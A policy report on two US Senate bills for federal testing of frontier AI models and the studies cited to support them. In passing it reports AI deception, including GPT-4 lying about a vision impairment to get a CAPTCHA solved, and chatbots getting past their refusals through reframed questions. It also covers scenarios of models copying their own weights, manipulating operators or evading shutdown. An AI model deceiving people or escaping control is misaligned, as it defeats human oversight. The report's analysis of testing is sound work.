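# Federal bills for government testing of AI models, and the test findings used to argue for them

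## Background: how AI models are tested and how the results reach a bill

Since 2024, members of the US Congress have proposed that a federal body test the most powerful AI models, or review tests of them, before developers release them. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues outlined the older of the two main proposals in April 2024. The proposal reached the U.S. Senate as the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, which would create an office in the Commerce Department to review such models for weapons and cyberattack risks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal brought the newer proposal to the U.S. Senate as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, partly to give Congress data for later regulation.

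Neither bill is law. Senators introduced both and the Senate referred each to a committee, but these are only the first steps. The sponsors of both bills have pointed to findings about AI models as a reason to act. To judge that argument, readers need some knowledge of what the tests measure and how much support a citation in or around a bill provides.

### What testers ask, and who they are

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models are hard to test because they can do so many kinds of tasks. A model that drafts cover letters will also answer questions about virology or write code that scans a network. When training ends, not even the developer knows everything the model can do, so people find out by trying it on different tasks.

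Developers do most of the testing. Their staff can use a model before anyone else, including versions not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers also bring in outside evaluators, small specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which work with the access and deadlines that the developer agrees to. Some governments have testing institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Once a model is public, academics and think tanks can test the released version without permission.

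These testers check whether a model can help with, or carry out, something seriously harmful if somebody tries to make it do so. A test of this is called a *dangerous-capability evaluation*. They also check how the model tends to behave when nobody is steering it towards harm, for example whether it deceives the people running it or works around an instruction to shut down.

Capability tests and behaviour tests have different weaknesses. Success at a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or gave the model poor tools. Results about behaviour depend heavily on the scenario. Testers often build an artificial situation with a conflict in it, and people can reasonably disagree about how much a model's conduct there shows about ordinary use. S. 5616 is about capability, specifically chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear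 (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. S. 2938 also covers behaviour, such as deceiving operators.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A model's capability alone doesn't show whether it has made the world more dangerous, because people can also get answers from a search engine. In an invented example, testers give 100 biology students a planning exercise and ordinary internet access, and 20 of them produce a workable plan. Another 100 students get the internet and the model, and 30 succeed, so the uplift is ten percentage points. Without the first group for comparison, the second group's result could mean that the model is dangerous or that the exercise was easy.

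*Red-teaming* is testing in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output or behaviour. For example, a tester asks how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses. She then asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains her work, or breaks the question into twenty innocent-looking ones. If either approach works, she has found a weakness in the safeguards, but she has not yet shown that the answer is correct or that it goes beyond what a library holds. A successful red-team attempt and a measured uplift are therefore separate findings, though people who cite this research sometimes treat them as the same.

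Developers publish many of their results in a *system card*, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, includes a test by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center. In that test, the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. Because the developer writes the card, a senator who quotes one is usually quoting a company's account of its own product. That can make an alarming result more credible, because companies have little reason to invent one, and a reassuring result less credible.

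### Why the bills count training operations

If a law required testing only for "the most capable models," somebody would have to test a model to learn whether the law covered it. A law can avoid this problem by covering models based on their *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this from its hardware and schedule before training starts. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, though only roughly.

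The threshold in both bills, 10^26 training operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order's main category, the "dual-use foundation model", was defined largely by capability. It covered large, broadly trained models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception, even if the models had safeguards. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to turn this definition into technical conditions. Until that happened, a temporary threshold applied the reporting duty to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

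The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, though real clusters run below their maximum and would take longer.

Above that line, the order required companies to report their training plans, the security around their models and the results of red-team tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The reporting requirement did not make a model's release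 depend on its test results.

Romney and his colleagues said in their U.S. Senate letter (2024) to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators that they had taken the 10^26 figure from the order. Hawley and Blumenthal used the same figure in 2025. Neither bill includes the order's second threshold, which was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, and applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been reportable under the order but would fall outside both bills. The omission is particularly odd in S. 5616, because biological weapons are among the main risks it addresses.

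A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods let developers get the same capability from less compute. A dangerous model could in time fall below it. Both bills allow for updates to the definition but leave the decision to Congress. Under S. 5616, the Commerce Secretary would recommend any changes at least every two years. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

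The order lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's testing institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, remained in place and was renamed CAISI in 2025. By then, NIST had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, also relies on companies volunteering their models for review. A compulsory federal test would therefore need a new legal basis, most obviously a bill.

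### How far a bill has to go

A senator introduces a bill, and the Senate usually refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee, or a subcommittee, may hold hearings and then a markup, which is a meeting to propose changes. If a majority of the committee agrees, it reports the bill to the full Senate. The Senate and the House must then pass the same text and send it to the President, who can sign or veto it; a two-thirds vote in Congress overrides a veto. Most legislation never gets past the committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* (2025). A bill expires if Congress has not enacted it by the end of its two-year term, and sponsors who still want it have to introduce it again.

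The sponsors of S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Congress Docket's page on the bill lists its referral to the Commerce Committee that same day as the last action. The bill is better read as a worked-out position than as a serious attempt to pass a law that month.

The Senate referred S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, to the same committee on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027. LegisLetter's page on the bill gives the referral as the latest action, but The Lobby News' page lists hearings by the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The Senate referred the bill to a different committee, so the hearings entry may well be a mistake, or it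 may refer to a hearing on a broader subject.

### Where the evidence appears, and what it weighs in law

Evidence for a bill can appear in the bill's text, in a section of *findings*, which are statements of fact that explain why Congress is acting but create no duties. Killion's *Understanding Federal Legislation* (2022), a guide for congressional staff, explains that findings generally have no independent legal effect and cannot override the plain meaning of the rest of the law, though they can influence a court choosing between two readings of an unclear provision. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) calls them "generally unnecessary".

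Findings can matter when someone challenges a law as unconstitutional. Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, and findings can help show that an activity affects it, but they don't guarantee that a court will uphold the law. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down part of the Violence Against Women Act despite numerous congressional findings about the effects of such violence, because the link to commerce was too remote. Selling access to an AI model across state lines is plainly commerce, so findings would probably be less necessary to defend a testing mandate on this point. Findings about specific harms might matter more if a developer argued that the mandate restricted speech, since Killion says courts also consider findings in speech cases.

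The findings in S. 5616 cite a September 2023 hearing and list agencies and officials who had warned about AI and weapons, but they include no test results. Several of the findings repeat the April 2024 letter almost word for word but leave out its references to particular studies. S. 2938 has no findings section.

S. 2938 includes a *sense of Congress*, a formal statement of opinion, that advancing AI brings both opportunities and significant risks and that the country must set up a testing programme. S. 5616 has one too. Courts generally treat such language as "precatory", meaning that it expresses a wish, not a command. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016), it has no force of law even in an enacted statute, although agencies watch for it as an early sign of what Congress may do next.

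The hearing record, which is separate from a bill's text, contains witnesses' testimony and committee members' statements. Courts sometimes consult it as part of a law's legislative history when they interpret the law. All legislative history has only persuasive authority, according to Duke Law's *Federal Legislative History*, and judges normally give more weight to the report of the committee that recommended the bill, though neither AI bill has such a report.

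A sponsor's letter or press release ranks even lower because it is not part of Congress's formal proceedings, unless the sponsor enters it in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of debates. But the April 2024 letter, which has 28 notes, is backed by far more research than the text of either bill. The legal ranking matters only once a bill becomes law and reaches a court. Before then, sponsors use evidence to persuade other members of Congress, and a well-sourced letter may do that better than a page of findings.

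### Four things that sponsors cite

A *measured test result* comes from a defined task, a known model and some way of scoring, ideally with a comparison group like the students without the model in the uplift example. Other researchers can examine the method and perhaps repeat it. The result applies to the model tested, and newer models may do better. The senators' 2024 letter refers to work by the RAND Corporation, Gryphon Scientific and a group that included researchers from MIT and Harvard, but a research paper may describe a method, or a few conversations with a chatbot, without measuring uplift.

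An *expert's or agency's judgment* is the most common kind of evidence in the letter. The senators quoted Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, warning that AI would enable "increasingly powerful, sophisticated, customizable, and scalable capabilities" among attackers. They also quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory on what a small group with powerful enough AI tools could do in the future. People in these posts may know things they can't publish, which is a reason to listen to them but also means readers can't check their claims. A long list of agencies is also weaker evidence than it looks if they all rely on the same few studies. Senator Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, likewise appealed to what experts "believe" advanced AI "could one day" do. Tests of present models can support such a forecast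 only indirectly.

Sponsors also cite a *demonstration by one person*. The senators described an article by Matt Korda as "one alarming study", which overstates its rigor. Korda had got a chatbot to give instructions for a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. This is decent evidence that the chatbot's safeguards could fail, but it is only weak evidence of uplift, because nobody compared Korda's progress with that of a person using a search engine. He noted that his initial results contained information "broadly available online", though he added that further questions produced more precise recommendations.

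The last kind of evidence is *real incidents*, which happen outside any test, such as a break-in where investigators establish that the intruder used a model to write the malicious code. Incidents can show that the danger is not hypothetical. They are weaker evidence that a test before release would have caught the problem, which supporters of a testing mandate need to show. S. 2938 uses the term more broadly. Its definition of "adverse AI incident" includes "scheming behavior", meaning deception of a model's designers or operators, and does not require that anyone be harmed. A model that deceived its testers in a laboratory exercise would therefore apparently count as an incident.

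## The 2024 proposals: federal review of weapons risk before release

Romney, a Republican from Utah, signed the April 2024 Senate letter with Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island; Jerry Moran, a Republican from Kansas; and Angus King, an independent from Maine. The four accepted that AI might spread disinformation, help fraudsters, entrench bias and disrupt the workforce, but they left those problems to other bills. Their proposal in the letter would deal only with what they called "extreme risks", meaning AI helping someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

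The senators also meant to leave existing products alone. A release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described frontier models as "the most advanced AI models that are still yet to be developed". But neither the framework nor the later bill contains a cut-off date, so only the compute threshold excluded existing models. Once a developer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would be a current product that the rules covered. Journalists used "frontier model" more loosely. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* counted ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as frontier models, which could easily make readers think the senators wanted to license chatbots already on sale.

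The senators also wrote that regulation must let the domestic industry "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries" and must not shut out new companies. This is in tension with the rest of the proposal, because that advantage depends on the same models that most need a weapons check. The sponsors handled this by keeping the list of risks short and applying the rules to very few developers.

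### The April 2024 framework

The framework is about two pages long and covers a model's development from the purchase of chips to release. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases or heavy use to a federal overseer. They would also have to check who their customers were, particularly foreign ones. A developer would notify the overseer before training a frontier model. While developing the model, it would build in safeguards against the four weapons risks and protect the model against theft and leaks.

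Before releasing the model, the developer would need to have it evaluated and get a licence. The evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were good enough. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might get one for open-source release, which would let anyone download the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it on their own machines. A riskier model might go only to vetted customers, or to the public in some limited form. As a hypothetical example, the overseer could let pharmaceutical companies use a powerful chemistry model while keeping it off the open internet. The form of release matters because a developer can switch off a model it hosts but can't recall downloaded copies.

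The senators did not decide who the overseer should be. They offered four candidates:

- a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks;
- the Commerce Department, working through NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls;
- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and is used to handling classified information;
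- an entirely new agency, on the ground that the risks don't fit neatly into any existing agency's remit.

They asked for comments by 17 May.

### How a model would go through S. 5616

When the group introduced its bill on 19 December 2024, Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had joined as a fifth sponsor. The sponsors had settled on the Commerce Department as the home for a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with a background in national security. Under the U.S. Senate text, eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, would each lend the Office at least one employee for a year or more. The Office could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic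 AI Risks* (2024), a statement from an advocacy group, described "a team of 50 technical experts", but 50 is the cap on these special hires, and the Office's total staff could be larger or smaller.

Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set up the Office, and the Under Secretary would have a year from enactment to design the evaluation and issue the regulations. If Commerce took the full 180 days, only about six months would remain to write a test covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

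Some duties would apply well before release. Owners of the largest data centres would report the centres' location and ownership. Cloud computing companies and sellers of advanced chips would collect the names, locations and beneficial owners of their foreign customers, and flag any who looked like a security risk. Developers would have to follow federal standards on cybersecurity and red-teaming. Because those standards would be compulsory, Senator Hassan's office understated the red-teaming provision when it described it as helping developers to "identify" best practices.

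The central step is what the sponsors called a "take-home test", an evaluation that the government would write and the developer would run. It would have to measure whether the model's outputs raised any of the listed risks above a baseline of what a person could do without such a model. It would also have to allow some assessment of the training data and the weights. The developer would then send the results to the Under Secretary with written notice that it wanted to release the model.

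The Under Secretary could choose whether to review the model, and any review would have to finish within 90 days of the Office accepting the notice. Officials would score the developer's results against standard rubrics, decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, and check that the developer had followed the rest of the law. They could demand further "materials". The bill does not require them to run their own tests or expressly entitle them to use the model, although a broad reading of "materials" might include the model itself.

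So the government would mostly be reviewing tests that the developer ran itself. This is a serious weakness when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that tested half-heartedly would get results that looked reassuring. The rubrics would have to cover the effort put into testing as well as the outcome, and the bill leaves that to the Office.

If the review found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit the release. She would have to notify the developer within five days of finishing the review and explain why. The developer could then request a re-review, which the Office would have to prioritize and complete within another 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that failed the initial review but passed the re-review might have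 to wait six months or more, plus the time it took to fix the model.

Breaking any provision of the law could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law. The bill authorised $50 million for the Office, which Congress would have had to appropriate separately.

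### Gaps in the drafting

The bill does not require a developer to wait for the Under Secretary's decision before releasing a model. The developer would have to run the evaluation and give notice first, but the ban on deployment covers only models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. A company could apparently release a model the day after giving notice, with nearly all of the 90 days remaining. A later prohibition might still help if the company hosted the model itself, but it would come too late if the company had published the weights. This is a strange gap in a bill whose main purpose is review before release. The Commerce Secretary could close it, because the bill allows regulations on timelines, and presumably a Secretary who took the law seriously would do so.

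The prison term has a similar problem because it applies only to prohibited models. The Under Secretary can prohibit a model only after a review, and a review begins with the developer's notice. A company that released its model without doing the evaluation or sending notice would face daily fines and perhaps a court order, but apparently no prison sentence. An executive whose company submitted its model for review and released it after it was prohibited would risk ten years in prison. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024) reported that developers who did not comply would face criminal and civil penalties, which makes the criminal penalties sound broader than they are.

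The definition of a covered model is also odd, because it requires the model to be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this excludes models that nobody outside the company can use yet, which are the models the Office is supposed to review. A court would probably read the phrase to include models that a developer plans to release in the United States, since the Office would otherwise have almost nothing to review.

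The sponsors also advertised a "presumption of approval", and both FedScoop and the Center for AI Policy repeated the phrase, but it appears nowhere in the bill. The bill does let a model go ahead unless officials step in. A legal presumption would also set how strong the officials' evidence had to be before they could block a release. The bill has no such standard, and it doesn't specify what happens if the Office misses its 90-day deadline.

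### From a licence to a veto

The biggest change from the April framework is that S. 5616 would let a model reach the market unless the government acted, whereas a licensing system keeps it off the market until the government acts. Developers would no longer be delayed because an understaffed office hadn't reached their file. But the amount of scrutiny would depend on how many reviews the Under Secretary chose to open, and an administration that disliked the law could open none.

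The bill dropped both the licence and the tiers. The Under Secretary could prohibit a release or let it proceed, but the bill gives her no explicit power to approve a model for vetted customers only, though a developer might offer that restriction as a safeguard during the review. The bill also dropped the notice before training. The Office would know where a large data centre was but not necessarily what anyone was training there, although developers' reports on their red-teaming might give it some idea.

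The bill added radiological threats to the framework's list of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The framework had omitted them even though the senators' own letter mentioned a dirty bomb, which is a radiological weapon.

Moran said that the group had drawn on feedback from the technology industry, government and others, but the sponsors' announcement did not link any change to specific feedback. The end of licensing fits what IBM had asked for. According to Roll Call, Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, told reporters that the government should hold developers and users legally liable for harm instead of licensing models. He also argued that a large community of developers examining open models would find dangers that a single company might miss.

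Liability is a reasonable answer to many of the harms the senators had set aside, such as fraud, but a poor one to a biological attack, because a lawsuit would come after the deaths and the damages could exceed what any company could pay. In a report that Roll Call quoted, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued more generally that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Padilla's argument for openness is also limited because, although outsiders may well spot a dangerous capability in a published model, other people will already have copies of it by then.

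Nicholas Reese of New York University raised a more practical objection in PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*. He said Commerce and NIST were not set up as oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. He called creating a new agency an "extreme step" that would put another layer of approval between AI and the military and intelligence services, and preferred to use the Department of Homeland Security's existing office for countering weapons of mass destruction. S. 5616 would have granted those powers without creating a free-standing agency. It would still have added the extra layer of approval, because it contains no exemption for defence customers. Giving the Pentagon access to a new covered model would count as deploying it, so the developer would have to evaluate the model and notify the Office.

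In AdvaMed's *Proposed Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (2024), the trade association's medical imaging division, which represents makers of MRI and CT scanners, endorsed the senators' framework. It supported the limit to frontier models and asked the senators to distinguish these clearly from the AI in medical devices. This is some evidence that the narrow scope would reduce opposition from other industries. It is much weaker evidence about the burden on frontier developers, because AdvaMed expected the law not to affect its members.

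### MIRI's objection: misuse is only part of the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted the framework to do more. In its response, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI called the proposal an excellent first step but criticized the senators mainly for considering only deliberate misuse of AI. MIRI argued that a model might also cause a catastrophe when its users meant no harm, because nobody understands how these systems work inside well enough to predict what they will do in a new situation. It called this risk *model autonomy*. Its examples included a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another location, or manipulates its operators.

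MIRI had only modest evidence that this had already begun. It cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had threatened users in 2023, and acknowledged that the harm was minor. The incident shows that a large company could release a model that behaved in ways the company had not intended, but not that a model could escape human control. MIRI's case for that was a forecast about more capable systems. The senators' case about weapons was also largely a forecast, so they could hardly reject MIRI's concern just for being one.

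If the objection is right, the review has the wrong timing as well as the wrong subject. A check before release makes sense for terrorism, because a terrorist needs access to a model before he can misuse it. But a model that acts on its own could do damage during training or internal use. MIRI therefore wanted evaluations from the training stage onward. Under S. 5616, the evaluation would come only before deployment, which the bill defines as giving someone outside the developer access. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year without running the federal test.

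The bill explicitly went against MIRI's main recommendation. Section 5(c)(1)(D) would forbid the Under Secretary to require evaluations for anything other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and section 5(b)(2)(B) would place a matching limit on the red-teaming standards. The Under Secretary could not add a test for deception, even if convinced that models were deceiving their operators. The Under Secretary could mention the problem in the Office's studies for Congress on "unforeseen challenges and new risks", but the first would not be due until three years after enactment.

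The two kinds of risk partly overlap. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is informative whether a criminal or the model itself initiates the attack, so the evaluation would have covered part of what worried MIRI. But it would have measured only ability, and the bill would not have let the Office require a test of whether a model is inclined to attack without being asked.

The best defence of the senators' choice is in MIRI's response, where MIRI conceded that testing for autonomy is much harder than testing for misuse. A misuse test has to establish what a person can get a model to do, while an autonomy test has to find everything the model can do, and nobody had a scientific way to tell when they had found it all. Letting an official block a product on the basis of such a test would have invited arbitrary decisions. MIRI argued that the difficulty called for more research.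 That is fair, but it is a stronger argument for letting the Office add autonomy tests as the science improves than for requiring them at once, and Section 5(c)(1)(D) rules out both.

MIRI's other recommendations also fared badly:

- **The compute threshold.** MIRI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, what takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, which is how long the Commerce Secretary could wait before recommending a new definition. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the number itself.
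- **Removable safeguards.** Developers often make a model refuse dangerous requests by giving it extra training at the end. Further training can undo this quickly and cheaply, so MIRI wanted regulators to treat any model with public weights as though it had no such safeguards. S. 5616 has no such rule.
- **Outside audits.** MIRI said that AI companies "should not be responsible for grading their own homework". Under the take-home test, the government would do the grading, but the company would still produce all the answers.

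Some supporters nevertheless described the bill as if it had met the main objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed it as protection against both "misuse and misalignment", meaning, in the second case, a model pursuing aims that its designers did not intend. MacKenzie also wrote in the group's announcement, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, that the new Office would "evaluate and test" models. But the bill would cover misalignment only where it appeared as one of the five listed risks, and it would leave the testing to the developer. Romney may have encouraged this broader reading of a bill about weapons. In April he had spoken of risks to "our humanity at large", and he later told Roll Call that he wanted restrictions on actions with "existential" consequences.

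### The end of the bill

The proposal had little momentum in the Senate even before it became a bill. The senators had addressed their letter to Majority Leader Schumer and his colleagues, who published a policy road map on AI in May 2024. Roll Call found that the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk only once. In June, Romney said his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses".

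The Senate Commerce Committee was also considering a gentler approach. *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) describes a bill whose opening title covers voluntary standards and evaluation tools. In November, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Policy and several other groups signed a letter, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), urging Congress to finish work on the AI bills that committees had already approved. That request did not cover the Romney proposal, because nobody had introduced it yet.

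The day after S. 5616 was introduced, the Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the bill had come too late for that Congress, but called it a "vital blueprint" for 2025. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Romney, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day.

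## The studies behind the April 2024 letter

S. 5616 contains no test results, so checking the research behind it means going back to the April 2024 letter and its 28 notes. Most of the notes cite warnings from officials. A few cite tests of AI models, but those tests are weaker evidence than the letter implies.

### What the 28 notes contain

The first six notes concern the problems that the senators left to other bills. The other 22 bear on weapons and cyberattacks:

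| Kind of source | Notes |
|---|---|
| Reports by government bodies, one of them British | 7 |
| Testimony at hearings, and officials' speeches | 7 |
| Tests or demonstrations of a model | 4 |
| A company's written statement to a Senate forum | 1 |
| A nonprofit's report on AI and the life sciences | 1 |
| Four sources on cyberattacks, in a single note | 1 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 1 |

The two largest groups contain slightly fewer sources than notes, because the senators cited a statement by Rick Stevens and a Homeland Security threat assessment twice each. None of the notes leads to a test that a developer ran on its own model, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described his company's work on biological risk to another Senate panel in July 2023.

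The tests also cover the four risks unevenly. Two tests are about biology, one is about chemistry, and the fourth, Korda's conversation with a chatbot, is about a dirty bomb, which is not a nuclear weapon. For nuclear weapons, the senators therefore had only the judgment of agencies and experts. For cyberattacks, they had a journal article, posts by two security companies and a report by Europol, the EU's police agency.

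The senators summarized most of the biological research in one sentence, writing that findings from RAND, Gryphon Scientific and a group with members from MIT and Harvard showed that some models "could produce outputs that could assist" a biological attack or the development of a weapon. That is a low standard, since a microbiology textbook could also assist. The senators partly acknowledged this in the next sentence, writing that "much of this information can be found online by a dedicated party", particularly one with relevant expertise. They worried that non-experts could get the information from a single tool by typing in simple questions.

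This claim is about uplift for novices, but none of the research the senators cited compared novices who had a chatbot with novices who had only a search engine.

### The MIT classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to the senators' concern. It describes a one-hour session of an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Three groups of three or four people without technical backgrounds in the life sciences asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots to help them work out how someone could cause a pandemic. By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses and given general guidance on how a person might try to obtain one.

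The safeguards did little to stop the three groups. The chatbots answered most questions without refusing. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past the occasional refusal, and the third, which presented its questions as concern about laboratory accidents, met no refusals. This is reasonable evidence that a person who politely questioned the chatbots of mid-2023 could get answers that the developers had meant to block.

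The study is poor evidence of uplift. No group worked with a search engine alone, so nobody knows how much the participants could have found in an hour of ordinary searching. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it hard to tell what the chatbots contributed. They had heard experts discuss the subject earlier in the course, so they weren't typical novices. The researchers kept no detailed record of the prompts and wrote the paper from what each group reported at the end.

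Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They called the work a qualitative classroom exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one if deliberately released. The chatbots had also missed a requirement that would have made one of the viruses harder to produce.

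Their abstract is much bolder. It predicts that language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", even to people with little laboratory training. They reasoned that the chatbots had fallen short mainly because scientists had not yet publicly identified a pathogen that would reliably cause a pandemic. If scientists published one, people could learn about it from a chatbot. That may be right, but people could also find it with a search engine, so the argument still needs the comparison between chatbots and search engines that the exercise lacked.

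Soice and colleagues proposed three remedies: having outside specialists test models before release, removing the most dangerous publications from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA. They wanted testing for every new model larger than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so their rule would have covered far more models than the senators' threshold of 10^26 operations. A legislator could accept everything in the paper and still decide to begin with DNA screening.

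### The Carnegie Mellon chemistry experiment

Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, connected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to web search, a tool for running code, equipment manuals and a laboratory robot that handles liquids. They asked the system to carry out two standard reactions. It looked up the chemistry, chose ingredients from those available, calculated the quantities and wrote instructions for the robot. When it got the name of a piece of equipment wrong, it consulted the manual and corrected the instructions. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

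This is better evidence of practical ability than a chat transcript, because the robot made something the chemists could check. But it shows only what the system could do with harmless chemistry and a well-equipped laboratory.

The test of dangerous requests was much smaller. The researchers gave the system 11 prompts about illegal or tightly controlled drugs and known chemical weapons. For four of them, it offered a method and tried to look up how to carry it out. It refused the other seven, five of them only after searching the web for more information. The researchers called the 36% rate alarming and warned that a user could get around some of the refusals by misdescribing the request.

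With so few prompts, one more refusal would have lowered the figure from 36% to 27%. The figure also combines drugs and weapons, so it is not a rate for weapons alone, and mustard gas was among the requests that the system refused immediately. Nobody carried out any of the four methods, so it is unknown whether they would have worked. In one of the harmless demonstrations, the system planned a synthesis of the sweetener aspartame but left out part of the molecule. The study does not measure uplift, because no human chemist attempted the same tasks with a search engine.

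The senators cited the paper loosely. They wrote that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had "found" that language models can help with biological and chemical research but also "raise substantial concerns" about security. The phrase about concerns comes from the paper's conclusions, where Boiko and colleagues applied it to new machine learning systems and automated laboratory methods in general. It expresses a reasonable worry. The paper's actual finding was four answers out of eleven, and its laboratory work included no biology experiment.

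### RAND's interim report and Gryphon's statement

On 16 October 2023, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the report that the senators cited. It was an interim account of a larger experiment. Researchers playing attackers had questioned language models about fictional biological attacks, and some of the answers were worrying. In a newsletter that month, RAND added that it "remains to be seen" whether this was a new level of threat beyond what anyone could already find online. RAND's summary, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, also left the practical effect of such answers to future research.

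The senators' sentence about outputs that "could assist" an attack is therefore accurate but incomplete. RAND had offered those outputs as the reason for running a proper comparison, but the senators presented them as findings.

The letter's note for Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that specialised in biosecurity, cites a written statement by its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande. He submitted it in December 2023 to one of Majority Leader Schumer's AI forums for senators. The statement is closer to the testimony cited in the letter than to the research.

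### What Alstott told senators in September 2023

The strongest claim about existing models came from a hearing of the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight on 19 September 2023. Hassan chaired it, and Romney was the senior Republican. Both later sponsored S. 5616. According to the record, U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), both arrived worried. Romney said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, and Hassan said she too was more focused on the downsides.

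Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked on technology and security at the White House. In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he stated that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He said that this included the conception, design and implementation of an attack. He cited no study for the claim.

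Hassan then asked Alstott about the risk. She mentioned a researcher who had told senators the week before that his team had got instructions for a biological weapon out of Meta's AI system, for $800 and a few hours' work. Alstott said there was a risk and that "we are in the process of identifying" its present size. RAND was running what he called a "bake off" between teams with and without AI. He said the experiment was "not done" and that he couldn't comment on the intermediate results.

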